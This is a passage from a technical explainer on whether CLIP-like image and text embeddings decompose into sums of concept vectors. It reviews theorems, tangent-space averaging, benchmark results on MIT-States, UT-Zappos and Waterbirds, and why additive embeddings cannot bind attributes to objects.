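| red car | 2.7 | 3.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| red house | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| blue car | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| blue house | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

For the image (0.3, 0.5), red is about 3 times as probable as blue if the object is a car and about 25 times as probable if it is a house. Colour and object are not independent, but red is more probable for either object, and "car" is more probable for either colour. Classifying with the embeddings or with the sums gives "red car". For the image (0.3, −0.5), red is more probable for cars and blue is more probable for houses. Classifying with the embeddings gives "blue house", while classifying with the sums gives "red house".

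Trager and colleagues prove that the agreement in the first case holds for every mode-disentangled image. Replacing the embeddings with their sums never changes the predicted combination for such an image, whatever weights are used in the averages. Up to a constant, the score of the concept vector for "red" is an average of the scores of all the red phrases, so if red scores higher than blue in every context, it also scores higher on average. This helps to explain why sums can classify photographs well even when they reproduce the embeddings imperfectly.

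An unchanged ranking guarantees more, provided it holds for image vectors in every direction. The embeddings must then be exactly decomposable. To see why, consider the image vectors for which "red car" and "blue car" tie. They must be the same ones for which "red house" and "blue house" tie, and this forces the two differences to be parallel. The same argument for objects makes the other two sides parallel, and a four-sided figure with both pairs of opposite sides parallel is a parallelogram. (Trager and colleagues exclude the case in which all four points lie on one line.)

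CLIP's embeddings of real images occupy only one region of the sphere, so even if the colours ranked consistently for every photograph, that would test only some directions. Trager and colleagues expect embeddings to get closer to sums as the ranking holds for more images, but they do not give a rate.

### Terms for pairs and larger groups

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, extended the theorem to embeddings that are not sums. Their method splits the residual into parts. With three factors, every set of embeddings can be written in the form

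$$u_z = u_0 + u_{z_1} + u_{z_2} + u_{z_3} + u_{z_1 z_2} + u_{z_1 z_3} + u_{z_2 z_3} + u_{z_1 z_2 z_3}$$

The first four terms are the mean and the concept vectors. A pair term contains what two values contribute together beyond their separate contributions:

$$u_{\text{red, car}} = (\text{average of all phrases with both}) - u_0 - u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{car}}$$

The last term is the remainder. Each term sums to zero over the values of any one of its factors, which makes the decomposition unique. A set of embeddings is decomposable when all the terms for pairs and larger groups are zero. With only two factors, the pair term is the entire residual, such as (0, −1) for "red car" in the small example. For the MIT-States pairs, the pair terms could add 27,816 dimensions to the 359 of the mean and concept vectors, so the embeddings could depart from additivity in many ways.

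The longer formula can describe partial independence. Suppose the factors are colour, object and setting, and colour and object are independent given the setting. The colour-object term and the three-way term then vanish, while the terms that pair colour or object with the setting may remain. For any one setting, the embeddings still form parallelograms, but the parallelograms for "underwater" need not be parallel to those for "on a street". This may be why sums that included "underwater" produced poor pictures.

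The general theorem links each independence condition to a set of dot products that must be zero, and covers factors of images as well as captions. Suppose each property of a caption depends only on the same property of the image: the colour word depends only on the colour shown, and the noun only on the object shown. Then the colour vectors of images have a dot product of zero with the object vectors of captions, and vice versa. Trager and colleagues regard this as a weak form of alignment. It pairs the image and text versions of a factor without requiring them to lie close together, so it is compatible with the modality gap.

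### Structure that appears and disappears in training

The 2024 paper tracks these terms through training in a small experiment. The researchers generated triples of symbols, each with ten possible values, and trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict the third symbol from the first two. At each of 20,000 training steps, they embedded all 100 possible inputs and measured the size of the pair term relative to the embedding, counting only directions that can affect the prediction.

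In one version, the first two symbols were independent given the third, and each was a separate token, the unit of text a transformer reads. The embeddings were roughly sums before training and remained so. The untrained CLIP text encoder also produced sums when factors corresponded to words.

In another version, the researchers shuffled the 100 input pairs before feeding them to the network, so that neither token corresponded to a factor. The hidden factors were still independent in the data. The additive structure was absent at the start and emerged during training. The form of the input could not have supplied this structure, so it must have come from learning the probabilities.

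The remaining version used data without independent factors. The embeddings again started as approximate sums because the tokens were separate, but training destroyed this structure.

These curves are better evidence than the plots of "king" and "queen" because the researchers controlled whether the data had independent factors. The curves also suggest why a trained encoder can fit repeated words less exactly than a random one while fitting meanings better. But the researchers built the independence into the data and used a tiny next-symbol predictor, so the experiment can't show how close to independent the factors of real captions are.

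### What reliable generalisation requires

Uselis and colleagues examine what follows if a model succeeds with unfamiliar combinations. A training collection may have many photographs of a cat on a person and hardly any of a person on a cat, yet the prompt "a photo of a person" has to work for both. In their setting, each combination of factor values has one image embedding, and a separate linear classifier predicts each factor's value from that embedding. For CLIP, the embedded prompts serve as the classifiers. The image encoder stays fixed while the classifiers learn from a subset of the combinations.

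They impose three requirements. Divisibility means that every combination has a region of the embedding space where the classifiers give exactly those values. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted subset label every combination correctly, including those outside that subset. Stability means that classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input. Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility is useful on its own because it sets a minimum number of dimensions for a model.

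The theorem covers $k$ factors with two values each, and two rules for which subsets of combinations are permitted. The first rule permits any set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, just over half of them. The second permits any "cross", which is one combination plus the $k$ others that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors there are 1,024 combinations, so a subset has 513 members under the first rule and 11 under the second. Under either rule, if the three requirements hold and gradient descent trains the classifiers with the usual logistic loss, the image embeddings must be decomposable, and the step between the two values of each factor must be at right angles to the steps for all other factors. With two factors, the four embeddings must therefore form a rectangle.

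Additive embeddings alone don't guarantee that a classifier transfers to combinations it wasn't trained on. Suppose "blue car" is at (0, 0), "red car" at (1, 1), "blue house" at (2, 0) and "red house" at (3, 1), which form a slanted parallelogram. These embeddings are exactly additive, since changing blue to red always adds (1, 1). If a colour classifier is trained on everything except the blue house, the boundary with the widest margin is the line where the coordinates add up to 1, which puts the blue house on the red side. If the blue car is left out instead, the boundary is horizontal and the classifier labels all four correctly.

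### From the widest margin to right angles

The proof relies on the known fact that, when a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the classifier towards the one with the widest margin. That classifier's boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, and its weight vector points along the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all the points between its members.

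The cross centred on "red car" also contains "blue car" and "red house". The blue car is the only blue example, so it must lie on the margin of the colour classifier. Uselis and colleagues scale the classifier so that points on the margin score exactly +1 or −1. Every combination is the only member of its class in some cross, and stability makes the classifier the same for all crosses. Every red thing therefore scores +1 for colour and every blue thing −1, whatever the object.

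Next comes the direction of the shortest line. In the cross centred on "red car", it runs from the blue car to some point between the red car and the red house, so it either leans towards "house" or doesn't lean at all. In the cross centred on "blue car", it runs from some point between the blue car and the blue house to the red car, so it can only lean towards "car". Stability requires the two lines to have the same length and direction, so they can't lean either way, and both run straight from the blue car to the red car. That step is

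$$v_{\text{red car}} - v_{\text{blue car}} = \frac{2\,w_{\text{colour}}}{\lVert w_{\text{colour}} \rVert^2}$$

where $w_{\text{colour}}$ is the weight vector of the colour classifier. The same classifier serves for houses, so the step is the same for houses, and the embeddings pass the difference test. The right angles follow at once. Changing the object doesn't change the colour score, so the step from car to house, which is a multiple of $w_{\text{object}}$, must have a dot product of zero with $w_{\text{colour}}$.

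Conversely, if the embeddings are sums with steps at right angles, every permitted subset produces the same classifier. The shortest line between red and blue always joins two combinations that differ only in colour, because any other difference adds length, by Pythagoras' theorem. A cross contains such a pair for every factor. So does any set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, because the full grid consists of $2^{k-1}$ pairs that differ only in colour, and a set with more members than there are pairs must include both members of some pair.

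Unlike the probabilistic argument, the argument from generalisation predicts right angles between concept vectors. Some transformations change these angles without changing CLIP's probabilities, so conditional independence can't imply that they are right angles. The widest-margin classifier does depend on the angles, because margins are distances. Nearly right angles in a trained model would favour the argument from generalisation, but only weakly, because unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway.

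### How many dimensions the factors need

Divisibility by itself implies that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Choose two values for each of the $k$ factors. Each classifier then divides the space with one flat boundary, and the boundaries together must create at least $2^k$ regions, one for each combination. But $k$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most

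$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d < k$. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued factors.

The number of values per factor does not affect this bound. A model can place all the values of a factor at different points along one line, so $k$ dimensions are enough even if every factor has a thousand values, though this leaves little room between neighbouring values. Uselis and colleagues also consider classifiers that must give one fixed high score to every match and one fixed low score to every mismatch. With $n$ values per factor, these classifiers need at least $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions. For 100 factors with ten values each, the minimum rises from 100 dimensions to 901, more than the 768 of the CLIP model that Trager and colleagues used.

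In synthetic experiments, training came closest to the minimum of $k$ dimensions with ordinary cross-entropy loss and vectors of any length. A separate yes-or-no loss for each value typically required about $2k$ dimensions, and restricting the vectors to a sphere, as CLIP does, added roughly one. The bound assumes the model must distinguish every possible combination. A model could handle more factors than it has dimensions if most of their combinations never mattered.

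### How much the assumptions carry

Several of the necessity theorem's assumptions are far from how people train and use CLIP, which limits its relevance to the model. The proof covers only factors with two values. For factors with more, Uselis and colleagues show that one can construct suitable classifiers from additive embeddings, but ordinary training may not find them. The theorem also assumes that each combination of values has a single embedding, whereas photographs of red cars differ in many other ways that can change their embeddings.

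A larger gap is that the theorem assumes a fixed encoder and many retrained classifiers, whereas CLIP's developers trained both encoders together, once, on one collection. Nobody retrained the prompts on every permitted subset, so training put no direct pressure on the encoder to make such retraining succeed. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result describes the geometry an encoder would need to pass the test, but does not explain why contrastive training would produce it. They also report that when they trained networks from scratch on synthetic data, additive structure and right angles emerged, especially with many factors.

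The proof depends most on stability, which is also the hardest requirement to accept in its exact form. Without it, a classifier can be perfect while the embeddings are far from additive, because each embedding can move within its region without changing any label. Uselis and colleagues construct examples with perfect classification in which sums explain as little as 32% of the variance. Some stability is desirable in practice, since a classifier is not much use if its answers change with every new training sample. But the theorem requires the probabilities to stay identical, and the proof assumes they do so at every point of the embedding space, including points where no image lies. Uselis and colleagues leave the case of approximately equal probabilities to future work, so the theorem doesn't establish how close to additive the embeddings of a fairly stable model should be.

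### What happens during training

The conditional-independence theorem has a similar gap, since it describes a model that has already learned its probabilities. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) follows the learning process in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has only linear layers, and its last layer is always optimal for the current features. The data have two factors, shape and colour. The paper tracks α, the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square for red objects and the same step for blue objects. When α is 1, the two steps are parallel, though the difference test also requires them to have equal length.

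The final value of α depends on a ratio: the variance due to the interaction of shape and colour, divided by the variance due to shape alone. If this ratio is $\nu_x$ in the inputs and $\nu_y$ in the targets that the network learns to predict, then

$$\alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

When both ratios are 1/4, α ends at 0.6. When the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is zero and α reaches 1 however entangled the inputs are. CLIP matches images to whole captions rather than separate labels, so if the formula is any guide to contrastive training, we should expect CLIP's concept directions to be only partly parallel. In a real deep convolutional network, which Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, α did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

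Theory has mostly explained linear structure in a network's final layer, but experiments consistently find it to be stronger in the middle layers, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews research on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The theorems about CLIP, for example, apply to the vectors that enter its loss, at the end of each encoder. The survey also lists why some concepts become linear and others do not as an open problem. One proposal is that it depends on how often things occur together in the training data, but the evidence so far is a correlation. A broader review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings rather than a universal law.

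## How much of this structure do image embeddings have?

A researcher can write a caption for every combination of attribute and object, but can't find a photograph of every one. The training photographs of MIT-States cover fewer than 5% of its 28,175 attribute-object pairs, and few collections include unusual combinations such as a blue dog. Photographs also show things that are missing from their labels. A photograph labeled "a red car" may include a driver, a road and a blue sky, all of which affect its embedding.

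Another difficulty is that CLIP rescales its embeddings to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and a sum of points on a sphere usually lies off it. Trager and colleagues could ignore this for captions, but Berasi, Farina and colleagues argue in *Not Only Text* (2025) that one can't ignore it for images. They adapt the calculation of concept vectors to handle the sphere, missing combinations and cluttered photographs.

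### Averages on a sphere

The method starts by finding the mean of the training images' embeddings. The embeddings lie on a sphere, but their ordinary average lies inside it, so Berasi and colleagues instead use μ, the point on the surface with the smallest mean squared distance to the embeddings. They measure the distance between two points as the angle between them. No direct formula gives μ, so their program starts from the ordinary average, rescaled to length 1, and moves it along the surface until the embeddings balance around it. Three to five moves were enough in their experiments.

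They then place a flat space against the sphere at μ, as one might hold a sheet of card against a globe. In this "tangent space", each embedding $u$ becomes an arrow from μ. The arrow points in the direction of the shortest route from μ to $u$, and its length is the angle θ between them:

$$\text{Log}_\mu(u) = \theta\,\frac{u - \cos\theta\,\mu}{\lVert u - \cos\theta\,\mu\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \mu\cdot u$$

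In a flat space one can add and average arrows like any other vectors. The next step is to average the arrows of all the photographs of one combination, such as red cars, which cancels much of what varies from one photograph to the next. Photographs whose embeddings lie closer to that of the caption "an image of a red car" get more weight. The vector for "red" is then the plain average of these results over all the red combinations that occur in the collection. To get an embedding for any combination, including one that nobody has photographed, Berasi and colleagues add its concept vectors and map the sum $t$ back to the sphere:

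$$\text{Exp}_\mu(t) = \cos\lVert t\rVert\,\mu + \sin\lVert t\rVert\,\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

Suppose the sphere has only three dimensions, μ is (0, 0, 1), and the arrows for "red" and "car" are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4) in the tangent space. Their sum has length 0.5, so "red car" lies half a radian (about 29 degrees) from the mean, at roughly (0.29, 0.38, 0.88), which has length 1. Adding the arrows to the mean without mapping back to the sphere would give (0.3, 0.4, 1), which has length 1.12.

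If every combination is present, these averages give the best-fitting sums in the tangent space, as they did for captions. When some combinations are missing, the object vectors no longer cancel out of the average for "red". If the only red things in the collection are cars and apples, the vector for "red" will contain something of both. The supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) shows this effect in pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from such sums. The vector for "inflated" seems to have added round objects, and the vector for "boat" added water even when the researchers combined it with "desert".

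*Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already used the tangent space to find directions in which one class of words, such as adjectives, varies a lot and other classes vary little.

### Classifying photographs with image sums

Berasi and colleagues first plotted image embeddings for the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The four points formed an irregular figure when each came from one photograph, but nearly a parallelogram when each was an average over 30 photographs. Averages for six combinations of material and shoe type from UT-Zappos similarly came close to a triangular prism. A single photograph's embedding can still lie far from the corner it should occupy.

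They then used the sums to classify the test photographs of UT-Zappos and MIT-States, some of which show pairs absent from the training set. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on familiar and new pairs, in per cent. This mean is high only when both accuracies are high. For example, accuracies of 20% and 5% give 8%. In the "closed" setting, the candidates are the pairs that occur in the dataset, and in the "open" setting they are all possible pairs. The model is the CLIP ViT-L/14 that Trager and colleagues used.

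| | UT-Zappos, closed | UT-Zappos, open | MIT-States, closed | MIT-States, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 15.3 | 12.0 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| Caption sums, flat | 14.1 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| Caption sums, on the sphere | 18.9 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| Image sums, flat | 6.6 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Image sums, on the sphere | 29.3 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 9.3 |

On UT-Zappos, image sums on the sphere score almost twice as high as full captions in the closed setting. But the image sums come from labelled photographs of the same kind of shoe, about 1,400 for each material and 1,900 for each shoe type, while the captions use no training images. The result shows that the sums retain much of what the labels describe, but not that images are more additive than texts. On MIT-States, which has far fewer photographs per concept and less reliable labels, image sums do slightly worse than full captions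 in the closed setting and slightly better in the open one.

The advantage also depends on the model. SigLIP's captions classify shoes much better than CLIP's. With SigLIP, image sums score 41.3 in the closed setting on UT-Zappos, compared with 39.2 for full captions. On MIT-States, image sums score 27.3 and full captions score 39.7.

Curvature is probably not the main reason for the poor results of the flat image sums, although Berasi and colleagues conclude from them that one must respect the curvature of the space. According to the supplement, the UT-Zappos image embeddings lie on average 0.49 radians from their mean. Projecting a point at that distance straight onto the tangent space gives an arrow in the same direction as the curved method's, with length sin 0.49 = 0.47, only 4% shorter. The two methods differ more in the length of the final sums. The curved method returns every sum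 to length 1, but flat sums have unequal lengths unless one rescales them. A long sum can get a high dot product with an image that it fits badly, which could ruin the classification even if the embeddings were nearly additive.

A single tangent space may also be too simple for a varied collection of images. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) argues that CLIP's embeddings are better described as a mixture of clusters on the sphere than as one cloud. If so, a concept vector measured from the overall mean averages over these clusters, though the concept's effect may differ somewhat from one cluster to another.

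### Scoring the attribute and the object separately

Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, question whether the sums are needed for classification. To recognise a sliced banana, they compute the cosine similarity of the photograph's arrow in the tangent space to the vector for "sliced" and to the one for "banana", then add the two similarities. They tested this on five models and four collections, with all possible attribute-object pairs as candidates. The largest collection, VAW-CZSL, has 440 attributes and 541 objects, or about 238,000 pairs. Clothing16K contains only clothes. The table gives the harmonic means for CLIP ViT-L/14.

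| | MIT-States | VAW-CZSL | Clothing16K | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption of the pair | 8.03 | 0.74 | 91.67 | 11.76 |
| Separate captions | 10.56 | 1.51 | 85.33 | 9.61 |
| Image vectors, composed | 9.37 | 1.18 | 58.81 | 16.41 |
| Image vectors, separate | 10.90 | 1.77 | 92.23 | 8.04 |

On MIT-States, VAW-CZSL and Clothing16K, separate scoring beat composing for all five models. But even the best method in the table reaches a harmonic mean of only about 11% on MIT-States and less than 2% on VAW-CZSL. Random guessing among 28,175 pairs would be right about 0.004% of the time, so 11% reflects real information about the images, but it is too low for a reliable classifier. The vectors from photographs also add little to what the text encoder already supplies. Separate captions, which need no training images, come within 0.34 points of them on MIT-States.

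Composing two concept vectors gives different results from scoring them separately because separate scoring rescales them. The dot product of an image with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, but cosine similarity ignores the length of each concept vector. Scoring separately is therefore equivalent to scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them, whereas adding the original vectors gives the longer one more influence. Vaish and colleagues present their result as evidence that composing pairs is unnecessary, but it bears mainly on how to weight the parts and is compatible with embeddings that are sums.

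### Why the shoes are different

On UT-Zappos, composing is twice as accurate as separate scoring for CLIP ViT-L/14, and more accurate for the other four models too. The photographs all show a shoe on a white background, facing the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. Many materials also occur with only a few types of shoe. Vaish and colleagues suspected that the embeddings' low variance caused the gap. To test this, they whitened the embeddings, stretching the directions with little variation until those directions counted as much as the others.

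They also tried a second kind of concept vector, the "intrinsic primitive", which is the mean of the embeddings of all photographs with a given attribute or object, computed on the curved surface itself rather than in the tangent space. After whitening, the harmonic mean for separately scored intrinsic primitives rose from 9.33 to 22.80 for CLIP ViT-L/14, and they did better than composing in all five models. The tangent-space vectors also improved, from 8.04 to 13.75, but composing still did better than them in every model.

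Vaish and colleagues describe this as causal evidence that low variance made separate scoring fail. The experiment shows that the failure depends on how the embeddings are scaled. But besides increasing the overall spread, whitening changes the relative size of every direction and removes correlations between directions. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement.

### Hyperbolic embeddings

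Hyperbolic space has the opposite kind of curvature to a sphere, and its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space suits hierarchies. A general concept such as "animal" can lie near the centre, with "dog" farther out and "chihuahua" farther still. MERU is a vision-language model trained contrastively in hyperbolic space. HyCoCLIP, a later model, also learns from boxes drawn around individual objects and from the phrases that name them.

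The tangent-space method works here too, with different formulas for mapping to the flat space and back. Berasi and colleagues report in their supplement that, in the closed setting, accounting for the curvature raised MERU's harmonic mean from 5.1 to 16.0 on UT-Zappos and from 9.1 to 13.7 on MIT-States.

Vaish and colleagues compared MERU and HyCoCLIP with a CLIP model that has the same type of image encoder and was trained on the same images. With separately scored image vectors, the harmonic means on MIT-States were 6.64 for CLIP, 6.57 for MERU and 7.94 for HyCoCLIP. Changing the geometry alone made almost no difference on this test. HyCoCLIP may have scored higher because it was also trained on boxes.

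### Leaving out the background

If an image embedding is the sum of a bird vector and a background vector, one can classify the bird using only the vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird". Averaging captions over backgrounds had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 64.6%. Berasi and colleagues instead computed the bird vectors from training photographs. Most waterbirds in those photographs are on water, so a simple average of their embeddings would include much of the water vector. To avoid this, they first averaged within each combination of bird and background, then gave each combination equal weight.

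Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.4% for plain captions to 86.4%, slightly above the 86.0% of FairerCLIP, a method designed to remove bias. On CelebA it rose from 74.4% to 87.5%. (The paper's text gives the CelebA gain as 21.8 points, but the figures in its table differ by 13.1.) Using a quarter of the training images lowered accuracy by less than one point on either test. The improvement over averaged captions requires someone to label the background, or the person's sex, in the training images.

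Vaish and colleagues repeated the test with other models and somewhat different captions. The table gives their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in per cent.

| Model | Captions | Vectors from the tangent space | Intrinsic primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| CLIP, smaller | 36.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| MERU | 31.7 | 39.0 | 62.6 |
| HyCoCLIP | 20.3 | 38.3 | 62.6 |
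| DINOv2 | 42.4 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 again gains nearly 40 points. The hyperbolic models need means computed on the curved surface to gain a comparable benefit. Vaish and colleagues suggest that a flat approximation around the overall mean stays too close to the dominant backgrounds.

DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, improves little. Its average accuracy is about 85%, so its vectors do distinguish the birds in most photographs, but they fail on the unusual combinations. The arithmetic of sums allows this, because the photograph being classified still contains its background, as it did with averaged captions. If the photograph's arrow is the sum of a bird part and a background part, its score is

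$$v_{\text{waterbird}} \cdot t_{\text{image}} = v_{\text{waterbird}} \cdot t_{\text{bird}} + v_{\text{waterbird}} \cdot t_{\text{background}}$$

The last term is zero only if the background vector is orthogonal to the bird vector. This use therefore depends on both additivity and how close the concept vectors are to orthogonal.

### Explained variance on complete grids

Uselis and colleagues proved that reliable generalisation to new combinations requires both properties, then tested for them directly in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models of many sizes. They used three datasets that contain every combination of their attributes. PUG-Animal has 39,168 computer-generated pictures of 68 characters in 64 settings, with three sizes and three textures. dSprites has simple shapes that vary in colour, size, orientation and position, with 180,000 combinations in total. MPI3D has 64,800 photographs of real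 objects taken under controlled conditions.

An embedding contains much that has nothing to do with the factors under study, so they first trained a linear classifier for each factor. They then kept only the part of the embedding that these classifiers can use, whitened it, and found the concept vectors by averaging. The score is the share of the variance that the sums explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \lVert f(x_c) - \hat f(x_c) \rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert f(x_c) - \bar f \rVert^2}$$

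where $f(x_c)$ is the processed embedding of the image for combination $c$, $\hat f(x_c)$ is the mean plus the concept vectors, and $\bar f$ is the mean. A score of 1 means that the embeddings are exact sums.

Without whitening, one strong factor can hide a failure in the others. Uselis and colleagues give an artificial example with two factors in which the embedding contains no information about the second. The sums still explain 99% of the variance, because the first factor accounts for nearly all of it. After whitening, the score is 0.56.

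The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A CLIP-type encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the collection, and always lower than the trained models on the same collection. Image embeddings are therefore partly additive, and training makes them more so. But the random encoder also scored above zero, so some of the structure can't be due to training. In a picture of an animal in front of a castle, the animal and the castle occupy mostly different pixels, which may be enough for an untrained network to represent them partly as separate contributions.

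These scores aren't comparable with the 94% of variance that six directions explained in the grid of 36 captions about boats and other vehicles, because the caption embeddings were neither whitened nor restricted to what a classifier can use. The grids are also very different. In PUG-Animal, the sums have to fit thousands of pairs of character and setting, and in many of these the two presumably hide or blend with each other in ways that a fixed vector can't reproduce. The pictures that SigLIP 2 represents most additively tend to show clean scenes where the animal and its texture are easy to see.

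Concept vectors for quantities such as size and position vary in few directions. For size in dSprites, one direction accounts for at least 95% of the variation among the six values, so their vectors lie nearly on a line. Vectors for factors such as the animal's identity vary in more directions. These patterns are much the same in CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

### How close the vectors are to right angles

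To measure the angles, Uselis and colleagues subtracted each factor's mean from its concept vectors. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors from different factors, such as a colour and a position. An average of 0 would mean that every pair is at right angles. The trained models averaged about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder.

The trained models' concept vectors are thus nearly orthogonal, but this supports the theory less than it appears to. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the concept vectors are less orthogonal than random directions would be if embeddings used all dimensions equally. In fact, embeddings use some dimensions more than others. Random directions would average 0.1 in about 64 dimensions and 0.32 in about six. The improvement with training could therefore mean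 only that training spreads the embeddings over more dimensions.

Vectors within the same factor were more similar, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.53 to 0.55. Part of this follows from subtracting the mean, because three vectors of equal length that add up to zero must point 120 degrees apart, which gives an absolute cosine of 0.5.

Embeddings of ordinary photographs seem to separate less cleanly than those of the controlled collections. In MIT-States, Vaish and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 to 0.47 between the attribute and object representations. This is well below the 0.83 to 0.90 they found between the object representation and that of the whole pair, but it is not close to zero. They used a different measure from Uselis and colleagues, so the figures can't be compared directly.

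### Additivity and unseen combinations

If additive embeddings help a classifier generalize to new combinations, models with more additive embeddings should generalize better. Uselis and colleagues trained one linear classifier per factor on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. On all three collections, models with higher $R^2$ scores had higher accuracy, and the random encoder had the lowest $R^2$ and accuracy. The relation held for many other training set sizes, though it flattened where accuracy was already close to 100%. It also appeared on PUG-Animal when embedded captions replaced the trained classifiers.

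This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that additivity causes the better accuracy. A stronger model may represent all the factors more clearly, which would raise both $R^2$ and accuracy. Both measures also depend on the same classifiers, since the researchers computed $R^2$ only in the directions that the classifiers use. A better test would change how additive one model's embeddings are, keep everything else about the model fixed, and see whether its accuracy on new combinations changed too.

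### Structure without captions

DINO models learn from images alone, without captions that pair an adjective with a noun. They learn to give similar outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture. If the additive structure of CLIP's image embeddings came from the structure of sentences, DINO's embeddings should lack it.

In the survey by Uselis and colleagues, three generations of DINO models show the same relation between $R^2$ and accuracy as the vision-language models, and their $R^2$ scores are similar. When DINOv3 embeds dSprites images, changing the shape or the vertical position moves the embedding by a nearly constant step, and the two steps are almost at right angles.

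DINOv2 also does fairly well on ordinary photographs. Using separately scored vectors from the tangent space, Vaish and colleagues measured a harmonic mean of 8.22 for DINOv2 on MIT-States, compared with 6.64 for the smaller CLIP and 10.90 for the larger one. On VAW-CZSL, DINOv2 scored 2.05, slightly above the larger CLIP's 1.77. Captions played a small part in these scores because the method weights each photograph by its similarity to a caption, using a separately trained link to CLIP's text encoder for DINOv2. But DINOv2 still scored 8.04 on MIT-States with the intrinsic primitives, which use no captions, so the captions hardly matter.

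A model therefore doesn't need language to learn partly additive image embeddings. The theorem about independent factors can't explain DINO's structure directly, since it concerns the probabilities of captions. An explanation that covers both kinds of model has to rely on something they share, such as the way objects and their properties vary in the visual world, the design of the networks, or the need to generalise. Li and colleagues found that concepts are arranged similarly in separately trained vision and language models, which also suggests that the structure comes partly from the world itself.

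Captions may still influence which properties are prominent in the embedding. On Clothing16K, DINOv2 scored 33.71 and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 92.23, and on Waterbirds DINOv2 gained much less than CLIP from leaving out the background. A caption such as "a duck on a pond" names the bird, while nothing in DINO's training favors the bird over the pond. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models also learned from different images. In all these tests, people chose the factors and supplied the labels. The tests therefore show that DINO's embeddings contain directions for properties that people name, but not that the same properties would emerge from the embeddings without that guidance.

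### Building the structure in

Yoshikawa and Matsubara (2025) designed *PHyCLIP* to represent different kinds of concept in separate parts of its embedding. The embedding combines 64 eight-dimensional hyperbolic spaces, and the distance between two embeddings is the sum of their distances in those spaces. Yoshikawa and Matsubara intend each space to hold a hierarchy of one family of concepts, such as animals or vehicles, and the sum to capture combinations across families. They prove that even with only two concepts, each present or absent, no single hyperbolic space can reproduce the distances between all four combinations, but a sum of distances can.

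Training did not specify which family belongs in which space. After training, "a photo of a dog" was farthest from the centre in space 39 and "a photo of a car" in space 9, and a caption mentioning both a dog and a car was far from the centre in both spaces. A caption tends to stay near the centre of unrelated spaces, so its distances from the centres roughly indicate which families it involves.

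PHyCLIP classified 44.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 38.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same 14 million image-text pairs. Most of this gain doesn't depend on having 64 hyperbolic spaces, since a version with only one, which is equivalent to HyCoCLIP and uses the same boxes around objects, reached 43.8%. Replacing the sum of the 64 distances with the square root of the sum of their squares gave 43.3%.

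The design also handles swapped objects poorly. SugarCrepe tests whether a model can choose the true caption of an image over a slightly altered one, so guessing gives 50%. PHyCLIP had the best overall score of the models compared, at 78.3%. But when the altered caption swapped two objects, it scored 57.4%, below the 61.6% of a CLIP model trained with the same boxes. Swapping the dog and the car in a caption leaves the same animal and vehicle in the scene, so adding up distances over families of concepts does little to distinguish the two arrangements.

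## Why do these models confuse which attribute belongs to which object?

A sum of concept vectors can't record which attribute belongs to which object, because a red cube with a blue sphere contains the same four concepts as a blue cube with a red sphere, so the sums are identical. If a model does represent which colour goes with which shape, that information has to be in the residual, the part of the embedding left after subtracting the sum.

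Now suppose only that a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, whatever those are. The two scenes then differ by

$$(u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}) - (u_{\text{blue cube}} + u_{\text{red sphere}}) = (u_{\text{red cube}} - u_{\text{blue cube}}) - (u_{\text{red sphere}} - u_{\text{blue sphere}})$$

The right-hand side is the quantity in the difference test, which is zero when changing blue to red shifts the embeddings of a cube and a sphere by the same vector. A model that adds up its objects' embeddings can therefore bind colours to shapes only to the extent that those embeddings are not decomposable. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "red car" (4, 3) and "blue house" (0, −3) add up to (4, 0), while "blue car" (0, 3) and "red house" (4, 1) add up to (4, 4). Replacing each embedding with the sum of its concept vectors gives (4, 2) for both scenes.

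### Early tests

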